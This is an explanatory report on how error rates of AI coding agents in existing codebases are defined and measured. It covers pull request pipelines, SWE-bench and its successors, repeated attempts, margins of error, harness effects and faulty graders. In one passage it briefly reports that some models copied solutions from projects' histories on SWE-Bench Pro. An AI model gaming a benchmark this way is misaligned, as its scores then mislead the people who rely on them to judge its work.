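# Error rates of AI coding assistants in large existing codebases and how they are measured

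## What counts as an error when an AI assistant changes existing code?

AI coding assistants are programs that write and change software on request, using large language models that learn from huge amounts of text and code to produce more of it. People first used them mostly for short, self-contained pieces of code, but now also use them on mature projects that many people depend on. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a report by GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, that AI agents were proposing more than 17 million changes a month in June 2026. Published estimates of how often such changes are wrong range from a few percent to well over half, partly because people define errors differently and look for them at different stages of a change.

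### From an edit to a merged change

A project keeps its code in a repository, which holds the files and the full history of changes to them. A patch is a set of edits to those files, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Contributors to a shared project usually submit a patch by opening a pull request, which is a request for the project to accept it. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual process. The contributor works on a separate copy of the code, opens the pull request, discusses it with reviewers line by line and revises it. If the project accepts the patch, somebody merges it into the project's main code. The people with the authority to review and merge patches are the project's maintainers.

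Automated checks usually come before human ones. A test is a small program that runs part of the project and compares the result with the expected one. In continuous integration, developers often add changes to the shared code and run such tests on each change. The checks can also cover formatting and security, according to GitHub's *Continuous integration*. A maintainer who dislikes a patch can close the pull request without merging it. Maintainers may also close a pull request with a good patch because the project no longer needs the change or somebody has proposed another solution, as GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* notes. Even after merging a change, the project can revert (undo) it.

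AI tools differ in how much of this work they do. Code completion suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. A chat assistant writes snippets in a conversation, and the programmer copies them into the code. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates GitHub Copilot's completions to June 2021 and ChatGPT to November 2022. A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps to finish a task. It works inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and limits. One product can offer all three, as GitHub Copilot now does.

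When a programmer ignores a bad completion, nobody records an error. Agents' errors are easier to count because an agent produces a finished patch that someone can grade.

### Why existing code is harder than a blank page

Unlike a new program, a change to existing code has to preserve existing behavior that nobody thought to mention, as well as do what was requested. Large projects have a lot of this behavior. For example, a function may have callers in files that the agent never opens.

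Deciding what counts as an error is harder when a system has many users. With enough of them, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of the system, whatever its documentation promises. Engineers at Google call this Hyrum's Law. Their example is the order in which a program lists the contents of a set, such as a Python set. Programmers shouldn't rely on that order, but some do, so a harmless-looking speed-up that changes it breaks their programs. Some languages shuffle the order on purpose to discourage this, and some code uses the shuffling as a poor source of random numbers.

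A change can also count as an error because it breaks a project's conventions. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules that a program can check. Only 12 of these rules resembled a rule in another project, and some conflict. Django, a web framework, requires an issue number in the message that accompanies each recorded change, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one. These rules were written down, but *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) relays one engineer's worry that software development is an oral tradition, in which the reasons for decisions are kept in people's heads. *PRAXIS* (2026) points out that an agent without this knowledge does not notice that it is missing and so does not look for it. Many projects now keep instruction files for agents, and *What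 Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one rule in 98.2% of the instruction sets it examined, most often about code conventions.

Tests should catch much of the damage, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and some fail to check even those. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for slow code and found that, in most cases, the tests merged with the fix also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not show whether the fix worked.

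### Incorrect, broken and unwanted patches

Take an invented online shop that stores its prices in cents. Its repository contains two functions:

```python
def apply_discount(amount, percent):
    return amount - amount * percent // 100

def total(prices):
    return sum(prices)
```

Somebody asks an assistant to let `total` take a percentage off the basket. A good patch changes two lines:

```python
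def total(prices, percent=0):
    return apply_discount(sum(prices), percent)
```

An incorrect patch does not do what the request asked for:

```python
def total(prices, percent=0):
    return sum(prices) - percent
```

A 10 percent discount on a basket of 2,000 cents should leave 1,800, but this code gives 1,990. For a basket of 100 cents, the code gives the correct answer, 90, so the patch passes if the tests include only that basket. A wrong or incomplete patch that the grader accepts is called a false pass. Incomplete patches count as incorrect even if the part they change is right. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the example of a patch that updates a program's JSON output but not its XML output.

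A broken patch causes a regression, meaning that something which worked before the change stops working:

```python
def total(prices, percent):
    return apply_discount(sum(prices), percent)
```

The new feature works, but `percent` no longer has a default value, so every older call to `total(basket)` in the shop's code now crashes. *SAFEdit* (2026), which sorts failed edits by cause, uses the same mistake to illustrate a regression.

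An unwanted patch works and breaks nothing, and a maintainer still has reason to refuse it:

```python
def total(prices, percent=0):
    return sum(prices) - sum(prices) * percent // 100
```

The arithmetic is identical to that in `apply_discount`, so the tests pass, but the shop now has two copies of its discount rule, and changing one won't update the other. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, had agents add to real Python libraries over five successive turns. The share of these task chains containing a rewritten copy of existing logic rose from 13.8% after the first turn to 50.8% by the fifth, while pass rates barely changed. This share can only rise, since a chain still counts after the turn in which a copy first appears. Human review may not solve the problem. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found more redundancy in agents'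 code than in people's, yet reviewers expressed less negative sentiment towards the AI pull requests.

A patch can also be unwanted because it breaks a project's coding conventions. Django's documentation tells contributors to test for true or false with `assertIs`, but Dang and colleagues show an agent's patch that uses `assertTrue` and passes the full test suite. Another kind of unwanted patch does more than the task asked. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes two patches for astropy, an astronomy library, for a task that asked for one new argument to a table writer. A 24-line patch added only the argument and passed. A 32-line patch also removed an existing variable and added a method the task did not call for, and it failed the hidden tests, which are used to grade a benchmark trial and are not shown to the agent.

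An edit outside the scope of the request can easily break code, so researchers have to decide how to classify it. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) labels a patch that is both a partial fix and a regression as a partial fix, which lowers its count of regressions. Still, the three-way split fits fairly well with how reviewers work. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to judge AI patches, the main reasons they could choose for rejecting one were failure of core functionality, damage to other code, and poor code quality.

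Security holes are harder to classify as either incorrect or merely unwanted. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reports that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks of one security benchmark. Such code does what the request literally says. It is incorrect only if the request also implied that the code should be secure, and most people would assume that it did.

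### One hundred attempts, from first test to reversal

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at changes to a large project. All the figures in this example are invented.

Eighty of the patches pass the project's own tests. A careful developer then writes stricter tests, with more awkward baskets, and ten of the 80 fail. The developer submits the remaining 70 as pull requests. Maintainers reject 14, mostly because the changes are unwanted, and approve 56. They merge 50 of these but not the other six, because somebody else has already solved the problem or the project's plans have changed. Over the following months, users have problems with two of the merged patches, and the maintainers revert them.

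| Stage (invented figures) | Patches entering | Found wrong | Error rate at this stage | Found wrong so far, of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project's own tests | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Stricter tests | 80 | 10 | 12.5% | 30% |
| Review | 70 | 14 | 20% | 44% |
| Merging | 56 | 0 (6 closed for other reasons) | 0% | 44% |
| Life after merging | 50 | 2 | 4% | 46% |

The same 100 patches from the same agent could have different error rates depending on what counts as an error. A company that counts only reversed patches as errors could report a rate of 4%. A benchmark with ordinary tests would give 20%, and one with stricter tests 30%. Counting every patch that did not become lasting code would give 52%.

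The 4% figure is low largely because the tests and the maintainers had already removed 44 bad patches, so it reflects their screening as much as the agent's performance. It is also a minimum, since the 48 surviving patches may contain faults that nobody has found yet. If the developer had skipped the stricter tests, the ten bad patches those tests caught would have gone to the maintainers, and it is unclear how many they would have caught.

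A rejected pull request does not always mean the agent made an error. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents and found a clear agent failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining third had no visible reason. Merging does not reliably indicate success either. In 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests, a reviewer had either asked the agent for revisions or fixed the code themselves.

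Researchers also have to choose how long to track each pull request. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) counts a pull request towards its merge rate if it is merged within seven days of being created. It counts a reversal if, within 30 days of the merge, a later pull request in the same repository has "revert" in its title and refers to the original. These rules are workable, but they miss reversals made after 30 days and repairs made under a title that doesn't include "revert".

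### The choice of denominator

The denominator of an error rate causes at least as much confusion as the numerator. In the invented example, the two reversals are 2% of all attempts, about 3% of submitted pull requests and 4% of merged changes. Measuring by lines of code makes the rate even less stable, because it then depends on the size of the reverted patches. Suppose the 50 merged patches added 5,000 lines in total. If the two reverted patches had 25 lines each, the project removed 1% of the agent's lines. If one had 25 lines and the other was a 975-line feature, it removed 20%.

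Whether a study counts by pull request or by line can change its result. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines that people and agents had added to 215 repositories, and compared how long the lines lasted before somebody modified them. A modification does not necessarily mean that the line was wrong. Within the same repositories, agents' lines lasted longer than people's when each pull request counted once, but this advantage did not appear when each line counted once, which lets long patches dominate the comparison.

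The failure rate for submitted pull requests depends on how undecided ones are counted. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 bug-fix pull requests, of which projects had merged 65.0%, closed 26.1% without merging, and left 8.9% open. The failure rate is 35% if open pull requests count as failures, 26% if they count only in the total, and about 29% if they are excluded.

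The error rate also depends on the size of the task. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents requests one at a time, and the agents completed 95% of them on average. They then strung requests into chains of 20, each building on the code the agent had already written, and counted a chain as complete if the final code passed every hidden test. The agents completed 51% of the chains. Much of the drop comes from compounding. If each request independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In the experiment, the agents finished 39% of the chains without missing a request or breaking a test along the way, and in another 12% they made errors but recovered by the end. Their error rate could therefore fairly be given as 5%, 49% or 61%, depending on whether the customer wants one change, 20 changes that work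 in the end, or 20 changes with no errors along the way.

Some projects distort the denominator by changing how they accept work. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* notes that a project that turns off pull requests drops out of every later sample of them. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from contributors no maintainer has vouched for. Each closure would look like a rejection in a table of merged and unmerged changes, even though nobody had read the patch.

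## How does a benchmark decide whether a change is correct?

A benchmark avoids several of these problems by fixing its tasks, and so its denominator, in advance. Every agent attempts the same changes, and a program grades every attempt in the same way. Many benchmarks for changes to existing code follow the design of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which builds tasks from merged pull requests because they often contain everything a task needs. A merged pull request usually resolves an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed with the project, and the issue can serve as the task description. The code changes are a reference solution, and the tests that came with them can grade other solutions.

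### From a merged pull request to a task

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that had been merged, linked to an issue in their text (with a phrase like "fixes #24"), and edited at least one test file. A script then turned each pull request's edits to test files into the hidden tests and all its other edits into the reference solution, the patch that the benchmark treats as correct.

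Next they restored each repository to its state just before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them. They applied the reference solution and ran the tests again. Comparing the two runs gives two useful groups of tests:

- A fail-to-pass test fails before the reference solution and passes after it, so it should detect whether a patch fixes the issue.
- A pass-to-pass test passes both times, so it should detect regressions.

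Jimenez and colleagues removed candidate tasks that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run. They also removed tasks whose tests called functions or classes introduced by the reference solution, since an agent would be unlikely to guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every 40 pull requests.

SWE-bench tasks come from large projects, with an average of 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, not counting tests. The average reference solution edits only 33 lines in 1.7 files. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) attributes this partly to the filters, because merged pull requests that also change the tests tend to be small, isolated bug fixes. A SWE-bench score therefore measures performance on the kind of maintenance work that is recorded in merged pull requests with test changes.

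### Grading an attempt

The agent receives only the issue text and the restored repository. When the agent finishes, the grader takes a fresh copy of the old repository, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the test files that the original pull request edited. The trial counts as resolved only if all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that the grader cannot apply scores zero. The average task has about 120 tests, and a patch that passes only 119 of them also scores zero.

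A short task from sympy, a Python library for algebra, appears in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The issue says that the function `kernS` crashes when somebody gives it the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The pull request that fixed the bug added this line to the tests:

```python
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

The call crashes on the old code, so the test fails. Any repair that returns the right expression will pass, however it works.

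The tests were stricter for a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue reports that Sphinx wrongly formats a section headed "Other Parameters" when a particular setting is on. Jimenez and colleagues gave the task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained on 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests. Its input was 1,558 lines long and included the full text of every file that the reference solution edits. SWE-Llama changed the right function, but its version behaves as if the setting were always on. The reference solution checks the setting first, as a neighboring function in the same file already did. One of the hidden tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares the output with the expected text. The two differed, so the trial failed, although the patch might have satisfied a user who had the setting on.

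The grader doesn't run the rest of the project's test suite, so it can miss a regression elsewhere in the code. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) defines *resolved* to mean only that the benchmark accepts the run, not that maintainers would accept the patch or that the tests cover everything relevant.

### Three successors

SWE-bench's automatic filters let through many tasks that were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to have 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task separately, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. This eliminated 68.3% of the screened tasks. From the rest, OpenAI made a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could and choosing the others at random.

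Most of the 500 tasks in Verified are still small. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and more than an hour for only 9%. The reference solutions for the under-15-minute tasks change five lines on average. The time estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain report a small check by METR in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of the under-15-minute tasks. Nearly half of Verified's tasks come from Django, and five projects supply over 80%.

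Scale AI, a company that produces data for AI developers, built SWE-Bench Pro from larger changes. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) excludes edits of ten lines or fewer, and its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines in 4.1 files. The benchmark has three sets of tasks, 1,865 in total, from 41 repositories. Anyone can download the 731 public tasks, and most published scores are based on them. Scale AI keeps another 858 in reserve to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public set. The remaining 276 come from the private code of start-ups.

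Pro also gives the agent more information than SWE-bench does. People rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements that match the hidden tests. Where the tests expect a function or class with a particular name, the task description includes that name. Deng and colleagues did this so that good solutions would not fail the tests over details nobody could know. The drawback is that Pro mostly measures whether an agent can carry out a detailed specification, which is only part of a programmer's job.

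DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, uses tasks written from scratch instead of old pull requests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes its results, describes 113 long tasks across 91 active repositories. *MemTrace* (2026) counts 35 tasks in TypeScript, 34 in Python, 34 in Go, and five each in JavaScript and Rust. The reference solutions are also new and were never added to the projects, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training, as *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) notes. The largest difference is in grading. People wrote a separate program for each task to check what the changed software does, whereas a test from an old pull request was written to check one particular solution.

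| Benchmark | Tasks | Repositories | Languages | Where the tests come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 12 | Python | Original pull requests |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | Python | Original pull requests, screened by developers |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public) | 731 | 11 | Python, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript | Project history, reviewed by people |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 | TypeScript, Python, Go, JavaScript, Rust | Written for the benchmark |

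Benchmarks with the same label can contain quite different work. Shayanfar and colleagues compared the reference solutions of five benchmarks by how widely each change spreads through a repository, how much it adds relative to what it removes, and how complex, busy and interconnected the affected code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these three measures, including a pair made up mostly of bug fixes. So if one agent scores 60% on one benchmark and another agent scores 50% on a different one, a reader can conclude very little about which agent makes fewer mistakes.

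### Scores from 2023 to late 2026

The best model in the original SWE-bench paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By August 2024 the top score on the full benchmark was 20%. That month OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new Verified set, about twice its 16% on the original. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which may explain part of the jump. But OpenAI also found that scores rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

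The top score on Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, after rising only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting Verified scores because of faulty tests and because models had seen some of the answers in training. It recommended Pro instead.

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI withdraws its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro too. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and reports that leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months. The rise looks less steep when measured from Deng and colleagues' own results table, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 already scores 43.6% and GPT-5 41.8%, with the full requirements supplied and up to 50 turns per attempt.

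DeepSWE's early scores were more spread out. ChatAI's *DeepSWE Is a New Coding Agent Benchmark* lists GPT-5.5 at 70%, GPT-5.4 at 56%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 54% and Gemini 3 Flash at 5%. Several generations of models have appeared since then, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page still lists the benchmark as unsaturated, meaning scores can still rise. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a newer, rival benchmark and says it separates models more clearly than DeepSWE does.

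Comparisons of the newest models now tend to use other tests. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports November 2026 scores on the FrontierSWE v2 benchmark of 69.9% for Claude Fable 5.2, 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a patch is good enough to merge, the same three models scored 49.1%, 42.8% and 41.1%. These scores do not show a decline from the 80% on Verified and Pro, because the tasks are harder and FrontierCode's standard is higher. The 80% also comes from earlier models, so today's models might score differently on the older tests.

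The Coding Agent Index, a combined score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has changed its contents for similar reasons. The firm dropped Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. DeepSWE replaced Pro, according to a talk summary from AI Engineer's 2026 World's Fair, but the index no longer includes it either. Version 2.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, gives equal weight to FrontierCode (132 tasks), Terminal-Bench (66 tasks that an agent performs through a command line) and a set of 124 technical questions. A third of the index therefore measures how well agents answer questions, and each Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as each FrontierCode task. A company that wants to know how often an agent's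 patches are wrong would learn more from the separate scores.

### One attempt or several

The same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, because a language model's output is partly random. Benchmarks therefore often run each task several times, and there are at least three ways to summarise the results.

Pass@1 is the share of all trials that succeed, and it estimates how often a single attempt will work. Epoch AI reports pass@1 for DeepSWE, where each configuration attempts the full set of tasks four times. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of *k* attempts. The strictest measure counts only the tasks that the agent solves in all *k* attempts. If an agent has a probability *p* of solving a task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*.

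Three invented agents, each making four attempts at 100 tasks, show how much the choice matters:

| Invented agent | Mean over single attempts | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 70% chance on every task | 70% | 99% | 24% |
| Always solves 70 tasks, never the other 30 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always solves 60, solves 20 half the time, never the other 20 | 70% | 79% | 61% |

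All three have the same headline score. The first agent could be very useful to someone with a reliable way to pick out the good attempts, such as a strict set of tests. Without one, that person has to guess which of four patches to use. The second agent is much safer for a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, provided the company can learn which kinds of task it always fails.

Models vary from run to run. When OpenAI audited Verified, it examined 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Some harnesses make several attempts at a task and submit the one that looks best, which hides this variation and raises both the score and the cost. Brand and Denain advise readers to look for the single-attempt figure because it is closer to what users of a coding tool will experience.

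### The margin of error

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks that its makers could have chosen, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. For a score *p* on *n* tasks with one attempt each, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way on Verified's 500 tasks, 2.9 points on Pro's 731 public tasks, and 7.4 points on DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The early two-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on DeepSWE (about two tasks) is therefore weak evidence that either model was better. The 14-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is much harder to explain by chance.

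Running each task four times averages out the agent's own inconsistency, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from using the same 113 tasks. At a score of 70%, the DeepSWE margin of error with four attempts per task is between 4.2 points, if every task is equally hard, and 8.4 points, if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. The interval on the DeepSWE leaderboard covers the variation between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

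Comparing two agents on the same tasks gives a more precise result than their separate margins of error suggest. Suppose agent A resolves 420 of 500 tasks and agent B resolves 400, a gap of four percentage points. If they attempted different tasks, the margin of error on that gap would be about 4.8 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But suppose they attempted the same tasks, and A solved 30 that B failed while B solved only 10 that A failed. Because they had the same result on the other 460, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points, and A is probably better. This calculation requires each agent's result on each task, which a published percentage doesn't include.

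All of these margins assume that the tasks are independent. That is doubtful for Verified, where an agent that handles Django code well gains on nearly half the tasks. The margins also don't account for faulty tests, which can push every agent's score in the same direction however many tasks there are.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness

Every score measures a model together with its harness, the software around the model. (Many papers call this software a *scaffold* and use *harness* for the infrastructure that launches and grades the trials.) The first SWE-bench results showed how much the harness matters. Claude 2 did not explore the repository itself. A search program chose some files for it, and it wrote a patch in one go. It scored 1.96% that way, and 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the reference solution edits. Asking it to rewrite whole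 files instead of writing patches cut the 4.8% to 2.2%. With the search program, the grader could apply only 43% of its patches, so more than half of its attempts failed before any tests ran.

Later harnesses let models search, edit and run code on their own, and scores rose sharply. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, ranged from 2.7% in an early harness to 28.3% in a better one. Similar gaps appeared on Verified, where Brand and Denain got 33% from DeepSeek's R1-0528 with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another harness. One likely reason is that some models often failed to call Brand and Denain's tools correctly, which ended the attempt. The benchmark counts these failures as coding errors, though whether it should is debatable.

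The clearest comparison is in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation. CAIS ran several models in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line. It also ran the OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and compared its results with those the developers had published.

| Model | Developer's figure | Codex | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
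| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |

Changing the harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 12.4 points, several times the margin of error, and so lowered its error rate on the same 731 tasks from 62% to 49%. The harness can also change which model ranks first. In Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by about six points, but by the model developers' own figures GPT-5.4 led by about four. A harness that helps one model may not help another, since Opus 4.6 scored higher in the plain harness than in its developer's published result.

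Some leaderboards run every model in the same simple harness. One SWE-bench Verified leaderboard uses a harness called mini-SWE-agent, which its maintainers say they do not tune for higher scores. All the current DeepSWE results that Epoch AI republishes also use mini-SWE-agent. A shared harness makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can understate the performance customers will get, because many use a model in a harness that its developer built for it. The fixed harness is therefore more useful to researchers studying progress in models than to companies choosing a tool, which would learn more from a test of the whole product.

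Smaller rules also affect the result. The DeepSWE figures count an attempt as a failure if the agent runs out of time or exceeds the amount of text its model can handle, but exclude attempts that stop because of a fault at the model's provider. Users can also choose how much effort a model puts into a task, and published comparisons don't always hold this constant. In the FrontierCode comparison from November, Fable 5.2 ran at its second-highest setting and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. More effort doesn't always improve the score. Franzen reports that Fable scored lower at its maximum setting than at the setting just below, and that the maximum setting cost an average of $44.70 per task, against $6.72 at high effort.

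## How often is the benchmark's own verdict wrong?

Besides false passes, a benchmark's grader can produce false fails, in which it rejects a correct patch.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Patch is correct | Right verdict | False fail, which lowers the resolution rate |
| Patch is wrong or incomplete | False pass, which raises the resolution rate | Right verdict |

If every quantity is a share of all trials, then

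true rate = resolution rate − false passes + false fails.

Suppose a grader accepts 60 of an agent's 100 patches, but 12 of those 60 are wrong and 10 of the 40 rejected patches are correct. The true success rate is 60 − 12 + 10 = 58%, only two points below the published score, even though the grader misjudged 22 patches. Most published audits recheck only the accepted patches or only the rejected ones. In this example, rechecking only the accepted patches would give an estimate of 48%, and rechecking only the rejected ones would give 70%.

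Here too, studies use different denominators, which makes their rates hard to compare. The 12 false passes are 12% of all trials but 20% of accepted patches.

### Correct patches that fail

Developers wrote most hidden tests to confirm that one particular fix worked, and had no reason to allow for other ways of writing that fix.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified looked for unfair tests among the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they found. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 of the 500 in Verified (about 16%), had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that OpenAI selected tasks because a model had trouble with them, so the audit shows how tests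 go wrong but not how often they do across the benchmark. The other 362 tasks probably have fewer tests that reject correct patches, since o3 kept passing them, but some of their tests could still be too weak to reject incorrect ones.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One of these tasks concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The issue is a request for pyreverse to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The original fix put part of the new logic in a function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the name does not appear in the issue. A patch that does the same work under a different function name crashes the test file before any test runs. OpenAI tried to screen out tasks like this when it built Verified, but missed this one.

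In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one sympy pull request fixed three issues, but the agent sees the text of only one.

OpenAI's broader audit of SWE-bench Pro, from July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first checked every task's instructions, tests and past attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review of the flagged tasks, with five engineers per task, 249 were judged broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the estimate could be low.

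OpenAI's count of broken tasks includes tasks with misleading descriptions and tasks whose tests barely check the requested feature, as well as those whose tests reject correct patches. Weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-based review. Weak tests produce false passes, so an estimate that 30% of tasks are broken doesn't show whether scores on Pro are too high or too low. Models clearly pass many of the broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model scores 80.3%, at least ten points of that score come from broken tasks, even if the model solved every sound one.

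Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked every task in Verified and the public part of Pro for tests that are too strict. They prompted two language models with each task's description and hidden tests to assess whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged a task only if both models' answers were no. On tasks where the answer was already known, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in the public part of Pro. One flagged task is to stop a Django date field from crashing when somebody submits an enormous year. The hidden test requires the field to return exactly the string `"0-0-0"`. A fix that returns what the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

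Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on the flagged Verified tasks, and regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best submissions. Of these, 61% now passed. Counting them as successes would raise each submission's score by 6.6 to 12 percentage points.

But weaker tests let more patches through whether or not the original tests were unfair. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu read fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way, so the authors treat the gain of up to 12 points as an upper bound.

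### Wrong patches that pass

People have known about false passes for longer. In SWE-Bench+ (2024), Aleithan and colleagues checked 251 patches from an early agent by hand. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that 12.75% of the patches were incorrect but passed. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's resolution rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97% once Aleithan and colleagues excluded passes that depended on weak tests or leaked solutions. Because the drop includes leaked solutions, it overstates the effect of weak tests alone.

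Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had a language model write extra tests, and two authors reviewed each case in which an agent's patch and the reference solution gave different results. They found 26 Verified tasks with inadequate tests, on which 92 of the 584 accepted patches were wrong. One task asks for a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a plotting library, to handle missing data. The original test removes values from both inputs at once, so it accepted a patch that raises an error when only one input has a missing value, which is surely common in real data.

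The same study found a more basic fault in the grader. The grader identified passing tests by searching the printed log for their names, and it sometimes misread results that ran over two lines. In one case it recorded "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Fixing the fault exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches on Verified, almost as many as the new tests did.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 accepted patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests, which the benchmark does not do, and found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something. Counting these patches as failures lowered the agents' resolution rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

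They then built a tool called PatchDiff to look for errors that the projects' own tests miss. It has a language model write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the reference solution, or the other way round. The tool runs each test 20 times with each patch to remove unreliable tests. PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the reference solution.

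A patch can differ from the reference solution and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One of the incorrect patches was for a bug in sympy, which wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user turned off automatic evaluation. The patch turned off the check in that situation, so sympy would now accept points whose coordinates really are imaginary. The undecided cases mostly depended on details that the issue did not specify. In one, an agent's patch lets users save a matplotlib figure and load it again, but the loaded figure loses its link to the drawing surface. The reference solution keeps the link, and the issue does not indicate whether anyone needs it.

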